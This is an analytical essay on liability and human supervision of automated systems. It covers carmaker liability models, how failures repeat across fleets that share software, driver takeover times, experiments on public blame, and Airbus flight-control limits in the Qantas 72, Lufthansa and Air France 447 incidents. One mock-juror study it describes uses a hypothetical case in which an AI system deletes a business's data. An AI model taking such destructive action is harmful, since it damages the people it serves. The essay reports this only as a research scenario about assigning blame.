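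The weak point is the operator's standard of care. The maker owes nothing if the operator was careless, so it has an incentive to record what operators do and prove them careless. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps operators careful, but that holds only if operators can meet the standard. If the law expects a driver to watch the road without a lapse for two hours, and hardly anyone can, the maker will usually find a lapse in its data. The driver then becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, while the maker's share of the harm and its incentive to fix the software both fall towards zero.

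Later models make the choice of liability rule look less clear. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a machine with an autonomous mode, which its maker maintains, and a human-driven mode, in which the user must take care. Strict liability and negligence both produce the right amount of maintenance and care, but generally the wrong amount of research and sales. In a revised version, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (Langlais and Li, 2025), the ranking of the rules depends on market size, and extensive strict liability never dominates. Langlais and Li assume that courts can tell which mode was appropriate, which is harder with driver assistance, where the software and the driver are both supposed to be watching the same traffic.

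Carmakers also buy software from suppliers, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar chain in which one company provides an AI model to others. Making the provider liable raises its investment in safety directly but can lower it indirectly. In one version of the model, the provider passes the whole cost of liability to its customers through its fees, and nothing else changes.

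### Careless drivers and slower adoption

One objection to making manufacturers pay is that drivers will take less care if somebody else covers the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. It can also affect people in ordinary cars, who may drive less carefully if they think automated cars have made the road safer. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) looks for liability rules that would prevent this.

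This is a good objection to a rule under which the maker always pays, but a weaker one to manufacturer residual liability, because careless drivers still pay under that rule. Drivers also have their own safety and licences to protect. *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) points out that insurance already weakens the threat of damages. A driver with a $1,000 deductible pays $1,000 whether the crash did $5,000 or $50,000 of damage.

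Another objection is that liability makes safer cars more expensive, so people keep driving dangerous ones for longer. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a single company that decides how much to invest in safety and when to launch an automated car. Using figures from the American car market, Dawid and Muehlheusser find that stricter liability makes the cars safer in the long run. But the company launches later and sells fewer cars, which gives it less reason to invest early on. If liability is too strict, it may never launch the car at all. They conclude that the early losses outweigh the later gains, and that a negligence rule or a minimum safety standard could do better.

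*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion, that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers speeds up adoption. In its model, people buy an autonomous car partly to avoid the effort of driving carefully and to shift liability to the manufacturer. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue that existing European rules will leave much of the cost of liability with the owners of automated cars rather than manufacturers, which also discourages early buyers.

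Surveys and market data on the effects of liability are inconclusive. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of companies said the threat of liability had led them to make a product safer, and about a third said it had stopped them from introducing a product.

The worry about adoption applies mainly to new models. Cars already on the road have been sold, and a delay in fixing a flaw in them only gives the failure more time to repeat. A legislature could reasonably be lenient with companies that launch a well-tested car and strict with those that are slow to fix a known defect.

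### How shared software multiplies a failure

The number of repeats before a fix depends on how many vehicles have the flaw and how often they meet the situation that exposes it. Shavell counts crashes by multiplying encounters by the chance of a crash in each one. The same method gives a formula for repeat failures:

**Expected repeats before a fix = fleet size × encounters per vehicle per week × chance of failure per encounter × weeks to fix**

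In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, the software sometimes fails to stop for a particular kind of vehicle. Each car meets one such vehicle a week and fails once in 1,000 encounters. If the company needs eight weeks to fix the software, it should expect 3,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 × 8 = 24 failures. Fixing it in two weeks would cut that to six. So would keeping the cars away from three quarters of the places where they meet these vehicles.

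A human driver with the same error rate would fail about once in 19 years. She might learn a lot from that mistake, but her neighbours would learn almost nothing from it. Drivers' errors are largely independent, though fog or a badly designed junction can mislead many people on the same day.

When cars in a fleet share software, the same error can occur in all of them. Dawid and colleagues treat encounters between cars as independent, a common simplification that keeps the mathematics manageable. This assumption gives the right average here but understates the risk of a very bad outcome.

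Suppose the new software has a one-in-ten chance of containing a serious flaw that makes it fail once in every 100 encounters, and otherwise never fails. The average chance of failure is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of failures over eight weeks is still 24. But the company will see either no failures or about 240. With 3,000 independent drivers who each fail once in 1,000 encounters, the total would usually fall between 14 and 34.

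Separate programs can also have similar flaws if their makers trained them in similar ways. Di and colleagues expect automated cars trained on the same scenarios to produce strongly correlated results. They discuss how to train the cars and haven't measured crashes, but if they are right, buying from two companies offers less protection than it seems to.

A shared error has the advantage of showing up quickly. The seriously flawed fleet would have about 30 failures in its first week, and each would be evidence about all 3,000 cars. The company can then stop the cars or send them all an update overnight, which nobody can do with 3,000 human drivers.

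An update can also put a new flaw in every car overnight. Suppose the original fleet's update fixes the old failure but makes the cars misjudge an ordinary situation once in 50,000 encounters. The new failure is 50 times less likely per encounter than the old one, which happened once in 1,000, but if each car meets that situation 50 times a week, the fleet will still have three failures a week.

The company could try the update on 150 cars first. It would then wait nearly seven weeks on average to see the new failure, while the other 2,850 cars together kept having the old one almost three times a week. Simulation can shorten the wait, but only for situations that engineers think to simulate. Some remedies also don't work, as Waymo found after a recall over how its cars behaved around school buses.

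Together, the two models can be used to estimate how much a company would pay to finish a fix sooner. Suppose one in twelve of the original fleet's failures leads to a crash that does $6 million of harm. Three failures a week then cause an average of $1.5 million of harm a week, and a company that bears a third of it would pay up to $500,000 to finish the fix a week sooner. With only 300 cars, it would pay up to $50,000, although the programming costs about as much as it does for the larger fleet. Liability therefore gives a company with a small fleet much less reason to fix failures quickly, even if each car is just as dangerous.

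### When fixing one part isn't enough

In both models, a failure has one cause that a company can remove. The sociologist Charles Perrow disputed this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that some accidents come from small failures that combine in ways nobody expected. These accidents are most likely in complex systems that are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene.

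In Perrow's theory, a new safety device can make a system less safe, because it adds a part that can interact with the others. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke loose there and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The theory is hard to test because Perrow gives no way to measure complexity or coupling, but it is a good reason to test a whole car after changing one part of its software.

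Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more optimistic. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when designers, managers and regulators fail to keep a system within safe limits, and it can happen even if every component works as its designer intended. Her remedy is to find out why those controls failed and correct the cause, which may mean changing how a company tests software or handles complaints.

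Her earlier investigation of the Therac-25, with Clark Turner, shows the difference. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer suspected a small switch, redesigned it and announced an enormous improvement in safety. More overdoses followed. Investigators traced two in Texas to a software error that appeared when technicians edited a treatment quickly, and another, in 1987, came from a different software error. An older model also had faulty software, but it had separate hardware that blocked the beam. The designers of the Therac-25 had left that hardware out, so any of several errors could injure a patient.

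A carmaker can make the same mistake. It might train its software to recognise a stopped truck from behind, and then one of its cars hits a truck lying on its side. In the repeat formula, the patch lowers the chance of failure in one kind of encounter and leaves it unchanged in the others. If the underlying weakness is that the car ignores stationary objects it can't identify, or that its driver has stopped watching, crashes will continue even though the company keeps announcing successful fixes.

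### What the models leave out

The carmaker in the first example knew that its flaw would cause ten crashes. A real company may have only one crash as evidence, with an incomplete recording and a disputed cause. If it expects only four more crashes, the $40 million fix appears to prevent $24 million of harm, and the company will reject the fix even if it would have to pay for all of that harm. Liability can't correct an honest underestimate, but it gives the company a reason to investigate.

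The repeat formula has a similar problem. It requires the chance of failure, which nobody knows until the cars have met the situation many times, and it assumes that this chance and the fleet size stay constant. Somebody also has to notice the failures, and when a car passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone, the only record may be in the company's own data.

None of these models measures whether carmakers fix defects sooner when courts make them pay more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews studies of products more generally, some of which find that greater liability has little or no effect on safety. Companies also respond to bad publicity and to regulators, who can order a recall no matter how small the maker's share of the damages is.

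The models also barely cover failures that spread between companies. A maker that pays for its own crashes has no direct reason to tell a rival how it fixed a problem, even if the rival's cars have the same weakness. Airline records go back decades, and researchers have used them to study whether companies learn from one another's accidents anyway.

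## Experiments on taking over and on blame

Guerra and colleagues would make the carmaker pay whenever the driver was careful. Their rule works well only if drivers can watch a machine carefully for a whole journey and juries recognise when drivers have done so. Psychologists and engineers have timed drivers taking back control of a car, in simulators and on the road. Other researchers have described crashes to members of the public and asked them who was to blame.

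### Why watching a machine is hard

Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about factories and power plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the computer fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. That expert then has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

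Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing, and someone who has to act within seconds has no time to find out. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge cited laboratory research by Mackworth, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

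Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the computer's work. Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

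Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and cars differ from the control rooms she wrote about. Most drivers still drive by hand some of the time, which keeps their skills up, and a busy road gives them more to look at than a row of steady dials. But drivers seldom have the several minutes that a plant operator may have to work out what is wrong.

### How many seconds a driver needs

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about drivers taking over from automated cars. It focuses on Level 3 automation, where the driver may do something else until the car asks for help. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

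In 520 cases from published studies, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds.

These times cover only the start of the response. Suppose the woman in the invented crash is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and her car can slow by 8 metres per second every second. Once she brakes hard, she needs 56 metres to stop. If she takes 2.72 seconds to respond, she travels another 82 metres before braking. The car would have to alert her 138 metres from the queue, or 4.6 seconds before reaching it. With a response time of 1.14 seconds, she would need three seconds' warning. In the crash, she noticed the queue about a second before impact, when it was 30 metres away. Even if she had braked at full force that instant, she would have hit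 the last car at about 74 km/h.

Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some take much longer than average, and a car that allows only for the average driver leaves them too little time. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers had little awareness of their surroundings after that long, and another which concluded that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. Recommendations in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. However, drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a safety margin.

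Earlier research found that takeover time depends heavily on the circumstances. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, which measured how takeover time varied with the time available, the driver's other activities, the type of alert and the urgency of the situation. In a 2017 paper by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers in non-emergency situations took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

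Some cars give far less warning than any of these studies recommend. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. On average, one car signalled the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are about a fifth of the average response time in the published studies. A driver who waits for such a warning will nearly always be too late, so the driver has to spot the problem unaided. Because the tests covered only two cars and a few situations, they don't show how common such late warnings are.

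Many takeover experiments are also small. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) had six participants in each group, and average reaction times ranged from 0.44 to 2.07 seconds depending on the display, the traffic scene and the driver's sex. One slow participant can considerably shift the average of a group that small.

### Takeovers on public roads

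Drivers using Level 2 automation often take over without a request from the car. Wang and Zhou collected 20-second clips of 16,446 takeovers from driver assistance, involving 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip combines video of the road with the car's speed, pedal and steering wheel use, and the status of the assistance system. They then excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206.

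The measure of danger was time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time-to-collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

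The result shows that danger often continues after the driver has responded, so a short reaction time doesn't guarantee a safe takeover. It doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. In the 40-metre example, slowing by 2 metres per second every second is enough to avoid hitting a vehicle that keeps a steady speed, yet time-to-collision falls for about a second before it rises again.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video, but the car's recorded data omitted it, showed it late or didn't match it. The invented crash could have started the same way. It isn't clear from the recordings whether the fault lay in a sensor, the tracking software or something else.

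Road data like these avoid the artificial conditions of a simulator, but they have other limits. Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the driver took over, so they can't say how often a driver should have taken over and didn't. Their video shows the road but not where the driver was looking. The drivers had installed openpilot, an open-source program that can steer a car or record what its factory system does, so they may be more interested in driving automation than most people.

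### When the car gives no warning

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested how drivers respond when automation fails silently. They also asked the drivers how much control and responsibility they felt they had, to compare their answers with what they did. The questions drew on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control.

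The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and were mostly students and researchers in Delft. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a country road and overtook slower traffic, and the participants could only steer. On every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit him if the participant did nothing.

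The drivers tried two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely. Drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger safety margin from collisions under shared control. George and colleagues detected the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time, but the safety margin doesn't depend on that measurement. Having the driver steer with the automation may therefore be a better design than relying on the driver to take over occasionally.

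George and colleagues predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their feelings, but found only one. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when they had to fight the wheel less, although the car was following a fixed path and could not understand them. Drivers who took over more often did not feel more responsible. Those who reacted more slowly tended to report having more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If these results hold up, a carmaker can't establish that drivers have meaningful control just by asking them whether they feel in control.

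George and colleagues call their results preliminary. The experiment is also a weak test of vigilance, because the researchers had warned participants that the automation might cause a collision, and each automated run lasted less than two minutes and contained a failure. A driver on the road may go months without a failure. The participants also couldn't get hurt in the simulator, and they couldn't brake. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Experiments like this can show which of two designs helps people react sooner, but not what proportion of drivers would have noticed the queue in the invented crash.

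### Whom people blame

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people take these limits into account. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car had been driving itself successfully for a long time. The car then encountered a situation it couldn't handle and signalled for Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

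The stories differed only in what Robyn had been doing:

- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds
- thinking briefly about dinner
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday

Beckers and colleagues included daydreaming because earlier research had found that people's minds wander when they supervise automation, often without their noticing. Participants rated how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were for the accident. All the ratings ran from 0 to 100.

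Robyn received about 65 points more blame than the car and about 56 points more than the manufacturer. Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware and less able to act, but they didn't shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. They blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for using the screen. The gap between Robyn and the other two was not reliably smaller even when Robyn had been paying full attention.

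With only about 50 people per story, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the data suggest a large one is unlikely. Even at the top of the estimated range, a driver rated 50 points less able to act would receive only about 12 points less blame.

When explaining their ratings, many participants said that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required, and had failed to supervise it. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react blamed Robyn less.

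Beckers and colleagues think a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to act at the time, and conclude that the public's judgements may be unreasonable. That conclusion seems too strong for the stories in which Robyn used the screen, because Robyn chose to stop watching the road, much as a drunk driver chooses to drink. The results are more troubling for the stories in which Robyn daydreamed, perhaps without noticing, or paid attention. But participants weren't told in any of the stories that Robyn couldn't have prevented the crash, and some may have assumed that an attentive driver who fails to take over must have done something wrong.

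Another problem with the comparison between short and long distractions is that, in the paper's summary of the stories, even the long daydream lasts only "a few seconds". If participants read it that way, it's not surprising that they didn't treat it as much worse than the short one.

### When the person and the machine both make a mistake

Earlier, Awad and Levine (2020) and six co-authors had compared people with machines more directly, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian. The main driver, human or machine, drives while a second driver supervises and can override the first. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the supervisor wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the supervisor does nothing.

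When only the supervisor made a mistake, participants blamed the supervisor, and it made little difference whether this was a person or a machine. When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The difference was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. It was smaller in the next three, and under three points in the largest of them, which had 2,000 participants.

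The gap arose mostly because people blamed the machine less when a human was also involved. The second study compared three arrangements:

| Who was driving | Blame for the car or its maker when it failed to avoid the pedestrian (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human supervising | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine supervising | 48.5 |

This differs slightly from Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the operator absorbs blame that belongs elsewhere. Here, the human's presence made the machine look less blameworthy. Low expectations of machines don't seem to be the reason, since an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reports that participants rated the person and the machine as equally competent.

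Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 198 people in one study and 317 in another several short stories about a driver who made a mistake and crashed. Some participants read that the driver was human and others that it was a machine. Overall, participants blamed the machine more for the same mistake, although the difference was small and, in the second study, inconclusive for easy driving situations. Participants in the second study thought a machine was more likely to make a mistake, so the extra blame didn't come from expecting machines to drive better.

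The two results are compatible because each of Franklin and colleagues' stories had only one driver. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but less harshly when a person was supposed to be watching it. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, with 2,647 participants, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues also found that people blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when the story gave no details of the accident. Judgements of how hard the driver had tried to prevent the crash were an important part of the explanation.

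Together, these studies suggest that a company may attract less blame if it puts a supervising human in the car, even if that person can do little to prevent a crash. If juries think the same way, the company will also pay for a smaller share of the harm and have less reason to fix its software.

People sometimes hold a human responsible even when the machine does all the driving. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a future ambulance whose crew would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Twenty-one said the crew on board would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary journey, eight chose the automated system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The answers were similar for emergency journeys.

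Respondents who chose the crew both times assigned it more than 80% of the responsibility on average. They were judging people in their own profession, so they may have been expressing a sense of duty rather than assigning fault. The survey covered only one fire station, so it can't show how common this view is.

### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

In most of these studies, participants could blame the car itself, which a court cannot do. In Beckers and colleagues' study, participants also rated each party separately, so they never had to decide who should bear the car's share of the blame. An American jury that divides damages must make the shares add up to 100% and can assign them only to people and organisations.

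Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, not vehicles. In one case, criminals clone a voice to make a kidnapping seem real. In another, an AI system deletes a business's data. Each participant judged two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. About 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

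Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same division of blame. The table shows the different ways two of them reallocated the AI's 15%, and the third participant's answer.

| Party | First division | The company takes the AI's share | All shares grow in proportion | Third participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 47% | 30% |
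| User | 35% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 73% of the 97 answers that had put fault on the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That percentage would measure bias only if the company should have taken the whole share. Someone who increased every share in proportion wasn't favouring the company, so a better measure is how often the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. This happened in 27% of the answers for which Nguyen and colleagues could calculate it.

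Either way, the victim can lose money. Under the simplest American rule, a court reduces the victim's compensation by their share of the fault. For a loss of $100,000, the victim would have received $90,000 under the third participant's first division of fault and $75,000 under the second. Some states refuse any compensation to a victim who bears half the fault or more.

Blame could shift in a similar way after a car crash. If a driver is injured while using driver assistance and sues the carmaker, any fault that shifts from the software to her reduces her compensation. If she hit a stopped car, the man in it did nothing wrong, so he would be unlikely to lose compensation in this way. But if each defendant pays only its own share, shifting fault to the driver means more of his compensation would have to come from her, and she may not be able to pay.

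Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users of generative AI. Under this rule, the victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant at fault. That would protect a victim when fault shifts from the AI to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

Jurors might then find a wealthy company slightly at fault just so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how their percentages would affect the payments. Under the rules with a sharp threshold, only 10 of 258 answers moved across it. This is reassuring, but the participants had already stated their views twice, and no real money was at stake.

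### What real juries might do differently

A short story gives participants most of the facts that lawyers argue about in a trial. Participants know that Robyn was reading the news, whereas a jury may have to infer what a driver was doing from data logs and witnesses. Jurors also hear from experts, who might explain how quickly attention fades and what the carmaker knew about it. Beckers and colleagues deliberately left this information out, and they don't know whether it would have changed participants' judgments. Of their 250 recruits, 201 had rarely or never driven a car with partial automation.

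The participants in these experiments answered alone, while jurors discuss a case and reach a verdict together. Discussion could correct a snap judgement, but it could also amplify a small bias. Franklin and colleagues argue that a slight tendency to blame machines could grow as people influence one another, because the majority view tends to spread. If seven jurors start out blaming the driver and five the carmaker, the majority view could spread in the same way.

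Research on real juries suggests other differences from the written cases. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hans in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured people who sued. They also cite Best and Donohue's comparison of American states, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states where the victim would then get nothing. That study is observational, so the states may differ in other ways, but it suggests that real jurors consider the consequences of their percentages, at least sometimes.

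Awad and Levine conclude that national safety rules may be better than leaving juries to set the standard for shared control, because juries could be too lenient towards faulty software. Their experiments support this concern but can't show how lenient juries would be. In the 2018 version of their paper, they argue that its stories are realistic because the results match the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when an unfounded rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. One example of press coverage is weak evidence about juries, and the jury in the Benavides case assigned Tesla a third of the fault.

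## Air France 447 and computers that limit the pilot

A driver can overrule driver assistance by braking or steering, but an Airbus pilot can't overrule a hard limit set by the flight computers. Such a limit can activate when nothing is wrong, as happened to a Qantas crew in 2008 and a Lufthansa crew in 2014. It can also switch off just before the crew needs it, as happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. French judges were still deciding who was responsible 17 years later.

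### How Airbus and Boeing divide authority

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a short lever beside the seat. The flight computers interpret its movements using one of several sets of rules called control laws. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes the laws of the A330, the type of aircraft that crashed. The table shows three of them.

| Law | What the sidestick controls | What protects the aircraft |
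|---|---|---|
| Normal | Forward and back: the load on the aircraft. Sideways: how fast it rolls | Limits on pitch, bank, load, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 2 | Forward and back: as in normal law. Sideways: the roll surfaces on the wings, directly | A load limit and a stall warning |
| Direct | All the surfaces, directly | A stall warning |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Increasing it adds lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls. In normal law the computers keep the angle below that point, even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. If the engines can't provide enough thrust, the aircraft sinks, but the wing doesn't stall.

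The computers need reliable speed readings to apply these limits. They receive three and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, or if the speed the computers are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate 2 and stop applying the stall limit.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits, which the pilot can override. Boeing holds that the pilot should have final authority because engineers can't foresee every emergency. Each pilot has a conventional control column, and the two columns move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing.

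Airbus gives more weight to the frightened pilot who has no time to judge where the limit is. Its two sidesticks aren't linked. The usual argument for separate sticks is that they are lighter, leave the instruments in clear view and can't both jam from a single fault. But the BEA points out that one pilot can't easily see what the other is doing with the stick.

Hard limits also changed how the aircraft feels to fly. As a conventional aircraft slows, the pilot has to pull back harder and harder to stay level, and that effort is a warning. An A330 holds its path without that effort. The certification authorities accepted this because the limits would prevent a stall. But in alternate 2, the stall limit is gone and the pilot still gets no warning through the stick. With too little thrust, the aircraft can slow until it stalls without anyone touching the controls.

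### When a hard limit receives bad data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when the nose of the A330 suddenly dropped. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

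The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the dives to two combined faults. One of the three units that supply flight data had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, probably by attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. To filter out such spikes, the flight computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds if one of the two main angle-of-attack readings suddenly differed from the others. But the filter failed if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, and the computers then pushed the nose down to correct an angle that the aircraft didn't have.

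Peer reviews, simulations and flight control tests in the early 1990s had missed this flaw. It had affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate the certification rules allowed for a failure of that severity. The ATSB found the crew had responded promptly and appropriately.

Investigators never found out what made the data unit fail. The same unit had failed in the same way in 2006, and another did so on a different Qantas A330 in December 2008, though the aircraft did not dive either time. Airbus issued a procedure for crews and then redesigned the filter so that similar spikes would no longer move the controls. The manufacturer of the data unit also agreed to improve the unit's self-test. The ATSB was confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. The redesigned filter works even though the cause of the failure is unknown, because the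 software only has to tolerate the bad data.

The new filter was for the A330 and the related A340. The smaller A321 has different flight computers, which responded wrongly to a different kind of bad data. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing near Pamplona in Spain. *Interim Report* (2015), from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, describes how the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft then began to descend. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had stuck, leaving only one good one. The system was designed to guard against a single bad sensor, and AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* explains that it had rejected the good one because it disagreed with the other two.

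The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. According to a summary of the BFU report, ordinary movements of the sidestick could not stop the false protection. The pilots ended it and regained their authority only by switching off two of the three air data units, which forced the aircraft into alternate law.

Stuck sensors had already contributed to the fatal crash of an A320 near Perpignan, France, in November 2008. Two of its angle-of-attack sensors had frozen, and Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered them when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier. On that flight the frozen sensors had the opposite effect, preventing the limit from activating when the crew slowed down to test it.

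About five weeks after the Lufthansa incident, EASA, the European regulator, issued an emergency airworthiness directive. In May 2015 it superseded this with EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), which dealt with replacing the sensors on the A320 family. The new directive also superseded two others from December 2012 and February 2013, so EASA had apparently been concerned about these sensors for some time. EASA issued another version in July 2015, and EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3* (2018) was its third revision. The BFU was still trying to estimate the chance of a repeat when it published its interim report.

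Soft limits would probably have helped the Lufthansa crew, who had time to pull against a false command. They might have done little on the Qantas flight, where the first dive lasted less than two seconds. Boeing's aircraft can also receive bad data, and a false angle-of-attack reading later led software to push down the nose of the 737 MAX.

### What happened on flight 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with three pilots. At about two in the morning, Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left the two co-pilots in the cockpit. The younger one, who was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, was flying from the right-hand seat. His colleague on the left had 4,479 hours. The captain had in effect made the less experienced man his deputy, but he didn't say so in front of them both.

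The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. At 2:10:05, while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60, though it was wrong for only 29 seconds. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law, which removed the stall limit.

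A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying corrected with large sideways movements of the stick and also pulled it back. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. In the BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed very little.

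The first pull on the stick is fairly easy to understand. The autopilot's disconnection had startled the pilot, and the blocked probes had corrupted the altitude reading, so the display falsely showed a loss of about 300 feet. The BEA found it harder to explain why he kept the nose up. He may have been concentrating on the roll or afraid of flying too fast. Before the trouble began, he had also wanted to climb out of the clouds.

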